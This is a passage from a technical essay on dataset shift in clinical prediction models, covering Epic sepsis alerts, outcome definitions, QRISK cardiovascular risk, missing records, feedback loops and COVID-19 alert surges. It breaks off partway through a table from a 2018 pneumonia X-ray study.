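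The researchers think the model relied on clinicians' suspicions. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, some of the model's inputs may encode those suspicions, since doctors order cultures and antibiotics only once they see signs of infection. Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.53 when they excluded only the scores after a blood culture order. Excluding only the scores after an order for fluids gave 0.61, almost the same as with no such restriction.

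Part of the drop occurs because a patient's record contains less information early in the stay. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell more, from 0.62 to 0.47, as expected if it depended partly on orders.

Taking each patient's highest score may have pushed the AUROC below 0.5 even if the scores were no worse than random. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay of patients without sepsis was 86 hours, so those without sepsis had more chances of a high score.

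The same method can favour the model in another hospital system. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest from the entire stay for everyone else. This ignores any earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. Because the study included emergency visits, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, which gave them little time to trigger a false alarm. The team argues that the resulting AUROC of 0.86 is too optimistic. When they counted predictions separately, they found 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six in the analysis by patient. They also simulated a common hospital practice in which staff mute a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first. The AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that came closer to onset.

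Version 2 seems to depend less than the original on what clinicians have already noticed. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 before any sign of clinical recognition, only slightly below the usual 0.82 to 0.92. When Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before orders for cultures or antibiotics, performance did not drop under Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event, and it dropped slightly under SEP-1.

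Keeping only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. This does not fit well with the study's conclusion that performance before clinical recognition was not significantly worse. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, possibly because sepsis was more common among the encounters left in this analysis. If so, the two AUROCs describe different groups of patients.

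The length of the prediction window can matter just as much. Ostermayer and colleagues tested the original model on 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, using the Sepsis-3 definition. The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits. Of these alerts, 7.6% were correct if sepsis had to follow within six hours, and 31.4% were correct if it could occur at any time during the visit or hospital stay. The difference comes from 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, but not in the required order or interval. The six-hour analysis counted them as not having sepsis.

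The 2021 gap in AUROC was 0.13 to 0.20. For comparison, the choice of scores changed the original model's AUROC by up to 0.40 at a single hospital with one definition of sepsis. Changing the definition changed version 2's AUROC by up to 0.09, and changing the health system changed the original model's by up to 0.19. Dutta and colleagues also cite an evaluation of the original model at another hospital, which used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. This suggests that using the codes raised the AUROC, but that hospital also had different patients.

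The definition of a case probably explains some of the gap, and the timing of the scores could explain all of it, depending on which scores Epic included. If Epic had used only scores from before the clinician intervened, its test would have resembled the one that gave an AUROC of 0.47 at Michigan, and the timing would make the gap harder to explain. None of these studies scored the same patients by both Epic's rule and Michigan's, so it is impossible to say exactly how much of the gap each factor explains.

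### Relabelling old records

Let Z stand for a patient's complete record, including test results, orders, diagnosis codes and the time of each entry. The features X are the part of it that the model can use when it makes a prediction. An outcome definition is a rule r that turns the complete record into a yes or a no:

Y = r(Z)

Suppose that a hospital replaces the rule r with a new rule s, while its patients, care and record-keeping stay the same. The joint distribution of X and Z is then unchanged, and the old records are enough to estimate the model's error under the new rule:

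error under s ≈ (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), s(zᵢ))

Here f(xᵢ) is the prediction for patient i and n is the number of held-out patients. The analyst applies the new rule to each old record and retests the model, without needing new patients or waiting for outcomes. Dutta and colleagues did essentially this with three rules. If the model performs poorly under the new rule, the hospital can also use the new labels to choose another threshold or refit the model.

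A certificate can cover several candidate rules at once. For one rule and 2,000 held-out patients, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality was 2.7 percentage points. To cover k rules, the analyst replaces log(1/δ) in the formula with log(k/δ), which gives a margin of 3.2 points for three rules and 4.4 points for 100. Covering a long list therefore widens the margin only a little, provided that the analyst can write down every rule on it.

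Sometimes an analyst can convert old outcomes to the new definition without the full record. For example, DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American psychiatric manual, merged autism and related conditions such as Asperger syndrome into a single autism spectrum disorder. Merging the older diagnoses in the same way accounts for the change of name, but not for any change in who meets the criteria. Splitting one old category into two new ones requires more detail than the old label contains.

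Applying a simple conversion rate is much less reliable than relabelling individual records. In the fever example, an analyst who knows only that the new rule counts 60 of the original 100 cases might multiply every predicted risk by 0.6. Like a new intercept, this matches the total but gives risks of 18% with a fever and 3% without. Relabelling gives the correct risks, 10% and 5%. A conversion rate works only if the new rule keeps the same share of cases in every kind of patient and adds no new cases.

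The sepsis definitions fail that condition. In the data from Dutta and colleagues, Sepsis-3 identified 2.8 times as many cases as SEP-1 at academic centres, 2.0 times as many at community hospitals and 5.4 times as many at small rural ones, though the last figure is based on only 19 SEP-1 cases. Among emergency patients who went home without being admitted, Sepsis-3 identified 374 cases and the Adult Sepsis Event identified six. The Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained antibiotic treatment, which few of them would have had time to receive in hospital.

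Relabelling also requires a rule detailed enough to run as a computer program, not just a name such as Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues measured organ dysfunction with the full SOFA score, which includes laboratory tests, while Tuttle and colleagues used the quick version, which needs only three bedside signs. Wong and colleagues required at least two doses of antibiotics, but Ostermayer and colleagues required only an order. Dutta and colleagues set onset at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, whereas Ostermayer and colleagues set it when the SOFA score rose. Some of the variation between these studies may therefore come from differences in their rules, even though they all use the name Sepsis-3.

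Old records can be relabelled only if they contain whatever the new rule requires. Billing codes cannot show whether a patient's organ function was getting worse. Even a complete hospital record leaves out illness that nobody investigated. Wong and colleagues note that their rule misses any patient with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics, and relabelling cannot recover those patients.

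When the target setting is a different hospital, the case mix often changes along with the outcome definition. Relabelling the development records corrects only for the change in definition. An analyst could then apply importance weights to adjust for case mix, but the result would be right only if patients with the same features had the same records, on average, at both hospitals. A target hospital with complete records can avoid this assumption by running the model on its own past patients and labelling them with the new definition.

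### Rules that nobody has written yet

An analyst cannot relabel records by an unknown rule. The only possible guarantee in advance comes from an assumption about how many patients the future rule will reclassify. For a model that gives yes-or-no predictions,

|error under s − error under r| ≤ P(s(Z) ≠ r(Z))

because the correctness of a prediction can change only if the patient's label does. Without a limit on the right-hand side, the future rule could reverse every label, so the bound excludes nothing.

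For a rare disease, even a tight limit on the rise in error rate is of little use. A change from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1 in the Mass General Brigham data would reclassify between 1.7% and 4.1% of encounters, depending on how many cases the two rules share. The error rate could therefore rise by at most 4.1 percentage points, but this limit is larger than the entire error rate of a program that never raised an alert, which would be 2.9% under Sepsis-3. The limit also barely constrains sensitivity, because reclassifying 4.1% of encounters could replace every case with a different patient.

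A team that built a sepsis model in 2014 could have tested it against the Sepsis-3 criteria only after their publication in 2016, but it could then have used its old records instead of waiting for new patients. Dutta and colleagues report that an updated version of another definition, the Adult Sepsis Event, is under consideration, and that the current version is the basis for a proposed national measure of hospital mortality. Hospitals could test their models against a draft of the update before it takes effect, or against several drafts if the final wording is uncertain.

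Changes in coding systems are also usually announced in advance. In *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million US adults around the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. Prevalence immediately changed by more than 20% in one in six diagnostic categories. A hospital could have prepared by coding a sample of stays under both systems and testing its models on each. Finlayson and colleagues advise retraining a model when its data cannot be mapped directly from the old format.

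### Incentives that change the records

Relabelling assumes that staff will keep records the same way after the rule changes, but payment rules can alter how they record cases. In a study cited by Finlayson and colleagues, recorded cases of non-severe sepsis doubled almost immediately after Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and a payment system that took more account of severity. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold and those of sepsis present on admission 3.8-fold, while the reported death rate among these patients fell.

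Hospitals are more likely to have started giving a sepsis code to patients they previously coded as having something else, such as pneumonia, than to have faced an actual epidemic that began on the day of a billing reform. If the added patients were less ill, the death rate would fall without any improvement in care. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients with a sepsis code die. If the hospital extends the code to another 100 patients, of whom 10 die, the death rate falls from 30% to 20%, although the same 40 people die under either practice.

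In the notation above, the process that produces Z changed, while the rule that counts every patient with a sepsis code as a case stayed the same. This is still labelling shift, but relabelling the old records with that rule would return the old outcomes. To predict the effect, an analyst would have had to know in advance how coders would respond to the money. After the change, a model that had been well calibrated for severe sepsis codes would have predicted little more than a third of the recorded cases.

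Such a change can also make a model look beneficial. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after staff began to receive alerts from the original Epic model. The study identified sepsis by billing codes, and alerts may lead staff to recognise and code milder cases. Some of the apparent benefit could therefore come from adding less severely ill patients to the sepsis group.

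Finlayson and colleagues recommend outcome definitions based on clinical data rather than billing. There is some evidence that these are more stable. In clinical data from 409 US hospitals, the incidence of sepsis did not change significantly between 2009 and 2014, in contrast to analyses based on insurance claims. A hospital can also watch for coding changes by applying a billing rule and a clinical rule to the same patients. If billed cases double while clinical cases stay level, a change in coding is a more likely explanation than a change in disease.

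Incentives can also affect how many patients meet clinical definitions. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event depend on orders for cultures and antibiotics, and Kamran and colleagues note that the SEP-1 quality measure encourages hospitals to treat possible sepsis early. If doctors respond by ordering more cultures and antibiotics for patients with borderline symptoms, more of those patients will meet the clinical criteria too, and both counts will rise together.

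## Changed relations between features and outcomes

Under concept shift, patients with the same features have a different risk than before, and neither importance weights nor the odds correction reliably fixes the predictions. Common causes include new treatments, unrecorded risk factors, changes in test ordering, and the use of the model itself. The change often does not show in the model's features, but a hospital may have other information that reveals it, sometimes years before the outcomes are known.

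### New treatments

Suppose that patients with certain features have a 20% risk of a heart attack, and that a new drug halves it. Once 60% of them take the drug, their average risk is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%. In general, if a treatment cuts risk by a fraction e and reaches a share q of similar patients, their average risk falls from r to

r(1 − qe)

A model fitted before the drug arrived will still predict 20%. If doctors give the drug mainly to high-risk patients, the model will overestimate high risks more than low ones, and its AUROC will fall too.

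Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a weaker example than they seem. English doctors use the QRISK models to decide who should take one, and the guideline threshold is a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10%. *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* (Pate, van Staa and Emsley, 2020) found that statins explained very little of the miscalibration of cardiovascular models, though Finlayson and colleagues cite it when they blame the adoption of statins for it.

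Pate and colleagues used the records of 3.9 million patients in England from 1998 to 2015, none of whom had cardiovascular disease or a statin prescription at entry. They fitted a model with QRISK3's predictors to patients who entered before 2010, and it substantially overestimated the five-year risk of those who entered later. Adding each patient's entry date as a predictor greatly improved the calibration. It lowered the average predicted risk of the later patients by about a third, from 1.28% to 0.83% for women and from 1.91% to 1.27% for men.

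The researchers then used a marginal structural model to estimate what the risks would have been if nobody had started a statin after entry. This model reweights patients so that changes in their health during the study no longer influence who starts treatment. Adding the entry date still lowered the average risk by 33.2% for women and 32.7% for men.

Arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. Only 1% to 2% of patients started a statin each year, so at most about 10% started one within five years. The study estimated that statins cut risk by 20% to 29%, so the formula above gives an overall reduction of less than 3%. Even if every patient had taken a statin from the first day, the risk would not have fallen by a third.

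The cause of the decline is unknown. Pate and colleagues suggest blood pressure drugs, changes in lifestyle or changes in how practices record disease. A change in recording would be labelling shift, though many of the events came from hospital and death records, which payment incentives affect less. The study design may also exaggerate the trend. Patients who entered after 2010 had recently turned 25 or joined a new practice, and people who move may be healthier than long-standing patients in ways the predictors do not capture.

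Statins have a larger effect on ten-year predictions for older patients. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021) studied 1.7 million people aged 40 to 85 and assumed, based on clinical trials, that statins reduce risk by 25%. For 65-year-old men, the average predicted risk was 17.3% when the model did not account for later statin use and 18.5% when it did. The first figure is the risk under usual care, in which some of the men will start a statin. The second is the risk if none of them do, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to prescribe one. It also stays the same when more patients start treatment.

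The cause of a trend matters when a hospital updates its model. If statins had caused the decline, an updated model would predict lower risks, and doctors might stop prescribing the drug that had produced them. An earlier study of English primary care, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019), found that allowing for the trend moved 56% of patients in a 2016 group from above the 10% threshold to below it.

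Prescription records show how many patients are starting a treatment, and trials estimate its effect, so an analyst can calculate the expected change in risk before any outcome data arrive. In England, this calculation would have correctly shown that statins made little difference, but missed the much larger decline in risk from other causes. That decline was already visible in the development data. The model with entry dates used only data from before 2010 and predicted lower risks for later patients, though this kind of forecast depends on the trend continuing.

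### Ten years of English records

Discrimination can also worsen over time. *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2022) compared seven models of heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease in 1.1 million patients in England. Three were established risk scores, including QRISK3, and three were random forests using the same predictors. The seventh, BEHRT, was a neural network that used each patient's whole history of diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures.

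The team fitted the models to patients whose five-year follow-up began in 2000 or earlier, then tested them on patients from each year up to 2010. Every model's AUROC fell as the gap from the 1999–2000 reference group grew, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. BEHRT remained the most accurate, but its AUROC fell more than the risk scores' did.

A pure prevalence shift would have left the AUROC unchanged. To look for covariate shift, Li and colleagues calculated a population stability index for each feature:

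PSI = Σ (p_new − p_old) log(p_new / p_old)

The sum runs over the feature's categories, and p is the share of patients in each. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change. Only blood pressure and smoking had values above 0.1, so the researchers suspect that concept shift played an important part.

But the index is a weak test. When the share of patients with a fever rises from 20% to 30% in the earlier example, the index is only 0.05, yet the AUROC of the fever model rises from 0.72 to 0.74. The index also considers one feature at a time, so it can miss a change in how features occur together. The change in smoking may partly reflect better records. Among men in the data Pate and colleagues used, the share with no recorded smoking status fell from 41% in the earlier group to 10% in the later one. Concept shift is a plausible explanation for the loss of discrimination, but the study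 does not rule out the other explanations.

Li and colleagues also refitted the models every year. The AUROC then varied by less than 2% between years, but calibration hardly improved, especially for heart failure, whose incidence had changed most. They say this is because an update can correct concept shift but not a change in the frequency of the outcome. This seems wrong as a general rule, because refitting a model to newer patients also adjusts it to how often the outcome occurs among them.

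The delay in observing five-year outcomes is a more likely explanation. Even the newest model is fitted to patients whose follow-up began at least five years earlier, so its predictions will always be out of date if incidence keeps changing. All the refitted models had the same delay, so their stable AUROC means only that the loss of discrimination had stopped growing.

### Unrecorded risk factors

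Suppose that among patients with the same recorded features, those with a certain tumour mutation have a 50% risk of relapse and the rest have a 10% risk. If 10% of them have the mutation, their average risk is 14%. At a hospital where 40% have it, the average is 26%, although the treatment and the biology are the same. With U for the unrecorded factor,

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σ P(U = u | x) P(Y = 1 | x, U = u)

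and only the first term in the sum has changed. As with frailty in the fever example, this would be covariate shift if the hospitals had recorded the mutation. Patients with the mutation would get a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 2/3, and the weighted development data would give the correct risk of 26% instead of 14%. Covariate shift in an unrecorded variable is therefore concept shift in the recorded ones, and the type of a shift depends on what the hospitals measured as well as on what happened to their patients.

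The six hospitals in the liver surgery study by Bertsimas and colleagues may be a real example. Among patients who had surgery alone, the share alive without a relapse after five years ranged from 22% at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore to 62% in Graz, Austria.

The recorded features do not seem to explain these differences. The figure at the Cleveland Clinic was 54%, more than twice that at Johns Hopkins. Yet Cleveland's patients looked worse on five of the model's features: larger tumours on average, higher levels of a tumour marker in the blood, and more cancer in the lymph nodes, outside the liver and at the edges of the removed tissue. They looked better mainly in having fewer liver tumours, an average of 2.1 compared with 2.9.

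Bertsimas and colleagues mention differences in standards of care and in how closely hospitals follow their patients, as well as unrecorded tumour genetics. More frequent scans find relapses sooner, so a difference in scan frequency would be labelling shift under the definitions used here. The hospitals may also have differed in which patients they chose for chemotherapy. About 71% of the Johns Hopkins patients received it after surgery, so the minority who had surgery alone may have been unusual in ways the features do not capture.

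Models fitted to the Johns Hopkins patients were well calibrated at some hospitals and very badly at others. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was below 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where relapse was about as common as at Johns Hopkins, but almost 35 points in Graz. A team that validated the models only in Rotterdam and Yokohama might have concluded that they worked everywhere.

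The true five-year risk differed by 40 points between Johns Hopkins and Graz. If the models overestimated risk for nearly everyone in Graz, their average error of 35 points means the recorded features accounted for only about 5 points of the difference.

A hospital could detect a change in a known factor by measuring it in a sample of patients. In the mutation example, suppose the developers had measured the risk of relapse with and without the mutation, 50% and 10%, in a separate study. A new hospital could then test 100 tumours and estimate its patients' risk without waiting for any relapses. If 40 tumours had the mutation, the estimate would be 26%, with a 95% margin of about 4 points. This works only if someone already suspects the factor and knows its effect.

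Bertsimas and colleagues propose a simpler check that does not require identifying the factor. A hospital compares the five-year results of its own past patients with those at the hospitals where the available models were developed, and chooses the model from the hospital with the most similar results. Models were better calibrated when the two hospitals' results were closer, with rank correlations of 0.80 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. This is expected because a model from a hospital where most patients relapse will usually predict too many relapses where few do. Because the check relies on past patients' outcomes, it will mislead if the hospital's patients or treatments have changed since then.

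### Changes in testing and recording

A hospital record shows only the part of a patient's condition that staff measured and wrote down. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Public data indicated that 76% to 90% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many of the tested adults had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly.

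Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients are vaccinated and have a 2% risk of severe illness, while the other 200 have a 10% risk. The old form records half of the vaccinations. The 600 patients with no vaccination on record therefore include 400 who were vaccinated and 200 who were not, and 28 of them, or 4.7%, become severely ill. The new form records every vaccination, so only the 200 unvaccinated patients have none on record, and their risk is 10%. The risk associated with a blank entry has risen even though the patients' health is the same. A model fitted to the old records would predict about 25 severe cases from the new ones, but 36 would occur.

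Recording "not vaccinated" separately from "unknown" would help. Zhou and colleagues prove that the change is then only a covariate shift, provided that values are missing at random or for reasons that depend only on fully recorded features. In the example, under either form, the risk would be 2% for vaccinated patients, 10% for unvaccinated patients and 3.6% for patients whose status was unknown. Only the number of patients in each group would change.

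Even without that distinction, a correction is possible if the old form missed vaccinations at random. The number of patients recorded as vaccinated doubles from 400 to 800, so the number of severe cases among them should double from 8 to 16. The old data contain 36 severe cases, which leaves 20 among the 200 patients with a blank entry. This gives the correct rate of 10%. The calculation doesn't require outcomes from the new period or an estimate of how many vaccinations the old form missed. In practice, omissions are rarely random. Patients who often visit the hospital are more likely to have complete records, and they also tend to be sicker.

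An analyst could see the jump in recorded vaccinations within days but could not determine its cause from the features alone. If the old records had been complete and a vaccination campaign had caused the jump, the old model's predictions would still be correct. To distinguish the two cases, the analyst would have to know that the form had changed.

The same problem arises with laboratory tests, because an order can reflect a doctor's suspicions. Orders used by the original Epic sepsis model may have reflected such suspicions. Finlayson and colleagues warn that if a hospital adds a test to a set that staff order routinely, a model that treats an order for that test as a warning sign may classify too many patients as high-risk. A new version of a test can also change what a positive result means. Older troponin tests, which detect heart damage, were positive almost exclusively during heart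 attacks, but newer, more sensitive ones are also positive in many other conditions.

*DeepJoint* (Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for a change in what staff observe and when. It assumes that the relation between patients' true condition and their outcomes stays the same. But the recorded features and their relation to the outcome can both change, so this shift is usually a mixture of covariate and concept shift.

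A follow-up by Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, used weekday and weekend admissions as a natural experiment. It covered 31,692 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital and predicted their survival from 21 laboratory tests taken in the first 24 hours. Staff ordered an average of 3.3 glucose tests per patient admitted on a weekday and 2.5 per patient admitted at a weekend, but ordered some other tests, such as calcium, more often at weekends.

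The researchers fitted each type of model twice, once to weekend patients and once to an equal number of weekday patients, and tested both versions on the same group of weekend patients. The first type used the test values in order but ignored their timing and which values were missing. The second added the number of times staff had ordered each test. The researchers' own model also learned to predict which tests staff would order next, and when. The table gives the C-index, a version of the AUROC for the time until an event.

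| Model | Fitted to weekend patients, 7 days | Fitted to weekday patients, 7 days | Fitted to weekend patients, 30 days | Fitted to weekday patients, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test values only | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.623 | 0.639 |
| Last values and test counts | 0.709 | 0.692 | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Also predicts future tests | 0.715 | 0.714 | 0.639 | 0.636 |

At seven days, the model that ignored ordering patterns had the largest drop in performance after the move. The researchers conclude that, contrary to a common belief, leaving these patterns out does not make a model more transportable. One reason may be that ordering patterns still affect which test values the model sees. Lasko and colleagues point out that results from patients whom doctors chose to test differ from those that untested patients would have had.

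The evidence is weak, however. Each C-index has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03, and at 30 days the model that ignored ordering patterns did better when fitted to weekday patients. In the reverse test, on the larger group of weekday patients, its seven-day C-index fell from 0.738 to 0.718, but the C-index of another model that ignored ordering patterns, using hourly averages of the test values, did not fall. Weekend patients also died more often (15.2% versus 12.7%) and may have been sicker on arrival, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of ordering habits from that of case mix.

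A hospital can monitor ordering habits much faster than outcomes. Its computers log every order, so staff can compare week by week how often and how soon they order each test. Laboratories also know in advance when they will introduce a new test.

### Models that change care

A model can change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see a high score and give fluids and hydrocortisone, which may prevent the fall in blood pressure. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk.

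The formula for new treatments applies here too, with q as the share of flagged patients who receive extra treatment because of the alert. Suppose the fever model flags all 200 patients with a fever, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without extra treatment. Staff treat five in six of the flagged patients early, and treatment prevents four in five cases among those treated. The number of cases among patients with a fever falls from 60 to 20, and the AUROC drops from 0.72 to 0.57, as at the concept shift hospital described earlier. If staff treated everyone with a fever and treatment always worked, the model would have helped to prevent 60 of 100 cases, but its AUROC would be 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

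*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) simulates this effect with a published model and real patient records. The researchers took patients whom the model had flagged but doctors had not treated, and assigned some of them a simulated treatment that prevented a chosen share of the bad outcomes. As the share of these patients treated and the share of bad outcomes prevented both approached 100%, the AUROC fell sharply, although the model predicted what would have happened without the extra treatment just as well as before. The researchers warn that a hospital might abandon an effective model because of such a drop.

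Refitting could also do harm. A fever model refitted after the alerts began would predict a 10% risk for patients with a fever. If staff then stopped treating these patients early, the risk would return to 30%.

A predicted risk can depend heavily on care, as it did in a well-known pneumonia model from 1997. Lasko and colleagues explain that the model estimated the chance of death under usual hospital treatment, and its developers hoped to use it to decide which patients could safely go home. In the data, pneumonia patients who also had asthma were more likely to survive because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had followed the model and sent them home, it would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk. The developers had stated that they assumed low-risk patients would do about as well at home, but this assumption did not hold for patients with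 asthma.

Feedback is hard to measure because other things change at the same time. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (2026) reports on a model that predicts death after surgery, which doctors used in a pilot. The AUROC was modestly but significantly lower than in the original study, and doctors had acted on some of the predictions. But the original data included outpatients, while the new test covered only inpatients. Excluding very low-risk patients could lower the AUROC even if no doctor had seen the predictions.

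A hospital knows when it switched on a model's alerts, and it can soon tell from its order records how often treatment follows an alert. It can estimate q by comparing this rate with the treatment rate during a trial period in which staff cannot see the scores. If clinical trials have measured the treatment's effect, the hospital can then predict how far the observed risk should fall and check that prediction against the outcomes when they arrive. The developers cannot make this prediction when they finish the model, because nobody has yet responded to its alerts.

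## Failures that fit several types or none

Two well-known failures are hard to assign to a single type of shift: the surge of sepsis alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the poor performance of pneumonia-detecting neural networks on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. Several types are plausible in each case, and the published data rule out only some of them. Other validation failures involve no shift.

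### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

The University of Michigan paused alerts from the original Epic sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the problem to changes in patients' demographics, which would be covariate shift. They also wrote that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. One of them chaired the committee that switched the model off, but their letter gives no data on the accuracy of the alerts.

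In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
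| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Cancelled elective operations explain part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. If the cancellations had removed only patients who would never have triggered an alert, and nothing else had changed, the share would have been 14% (953 out of 6,634). The actual share was 21% because there were also 410 more alerts a day.

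The timing also suggests two separate changes. In the first two weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 30% and alerts rose by 13%. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients fell by 5% and alerts rose by 44%, presumably because more of the patients had COVID-19.

The model is a fixed formula, so the share of patients above its threshold depends only on their features. The surge in alerts therefore shows that P(X) changed, but it is not evidence either way about P(Y|X). The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the alerts had become less accurate.

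A pure prevalence shift is unlikely. It would leave sensitivity and specificity unchanged, and in the 2021 Michigan validation the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations and 33% of those with sepsis. At those rates, the flagged share would rise only to 33% even if every patient had sepsis, but the share of patients with an alert more than doubled in the pandemic. The comparison is rough because the validation counted whole stays and the later study counted days.

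In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on both papers, offers two explanations for the spike. One is that the remaining patients were more seriously ill than elective surgery patients, and the other is dataset shift, which he describes as a loss of performance after a sudden change in case mix. Both explanations begin with a change in the patients, but they differ on whether an alert was still as likely to be true.

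Antibiotic prescribing may also have contributed. The original model uses antibiotics as a predictor. That spring, Michigan hospitals gave antibiotics early to more than half of their COVID-19 patients, although few had a confirmed bacterial infection, so an antibiotic order became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis.

### Whether viral sepsis counts

An alert for a COVID-19 patient may be true or false depending on the definition of sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, note that the consensus definitions have never specified a type of pathogen, though many clinicians and researchers think of sepsis as bacterial. At five hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, which also took part in the alert count, they found 1,469 admissions with sepsis caused by the coronavirus and 2,204 with presumed bacterial sepsis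 from March to May 2020. A bacteria-only definition would exclude 40% of these cases.

In the fever model example, the type of shift can depend on whether viral sepsis counts as sepsis, even when the patients, their illnesses and the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose that 140 COVID-19 patients with a fever join the 200 fever patients at the development hospital, 60 of whom have bacterial sepsis. In the Mass General Brigham data, 28% of COVID-19 hospitalisations between 2020 and 2022 involved viral sepsis, which would be about 39 of the 140. If only bacterial sepsis counts, the risk for a patient with a fever falls from 30% to 18%, the same concept shift as in the flu season example. If all sepsis counts, the risk is 29%, almost the same as before, so the change is close to a pure covariate shift.

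### Data that would decide the matter

Kamran and colleagues cite the nine-hospital study by Lyons and colleagues as evidence that the Epic model discriminates about equally well in patients with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. This is evidence against a general collapse in performance, but an alert may still have been more likely to be true in one group than in the other. For example, adding ten points to every COVID-19 patient's score would trigger many more alerts without changing the AUROC within either group.

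To choose between the explanations, a hospital would need each patient's score, COVID-19 test result and sepsis status from before and during the pandemic. It could then estimate how many cases to expect if only the patient mix had changed:

expected cases = Σ n_new(s) × r_old(s)

Here n_new(s) is the number of pandemic patients with score s, and r_old(s) is the share of earlier patients with that score who had sepsis. If the recorded number matched the expected number, covariate shift would be the better explanation. If it were much lower, the relation between features and sepsis had probably changed. Suppose 12% of alerts were true before the pandemic, as in the 2021 Michigan validation. Under covariate shift, about 164 of the 1,363 daily alerts would then be true. If none of the additional alerts were true, only 114 would be, or 8%.

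The hospital should repeat the calculation for patients without COVID-19. If their risk at each score had also changed, the cause would be a wider change in care, not just the new disease. Repeating the calculation under both a bacterial and a general definition of sepsis would isolate the effect of the definition.

Michigan might have been right to pause the alerts whatever the result. The 24-hospital study notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short, and that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

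*Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* tested automatically built models that predict death after surgery, and all of them became significantly less accurate during the pandemic. Weighting or rescaling the input features did not help, and neither did using only the most recent data. The best models during the pandemic mostly relied on different variables from the best models before it, or gave the same variables different importance. Concept shift would produce this difference, but chance and correlated variables can too.

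Timing can help to separate changes that begin together. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes an institution where, during the first wave, elective operations fell and patients had higher ASA scores, which grade how ill a patient is before anaesthesia. Anaesthetists also began to record the score more often. After the second wave the case mix was almost back to normal, but the more frequent recording continued. Later data could therefore show the effect of the change in recording without most of the change in patients.

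### The 2018 X-ray study

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and 1.0% from a patient care network in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each network's AUROC on images not used to train it.

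| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
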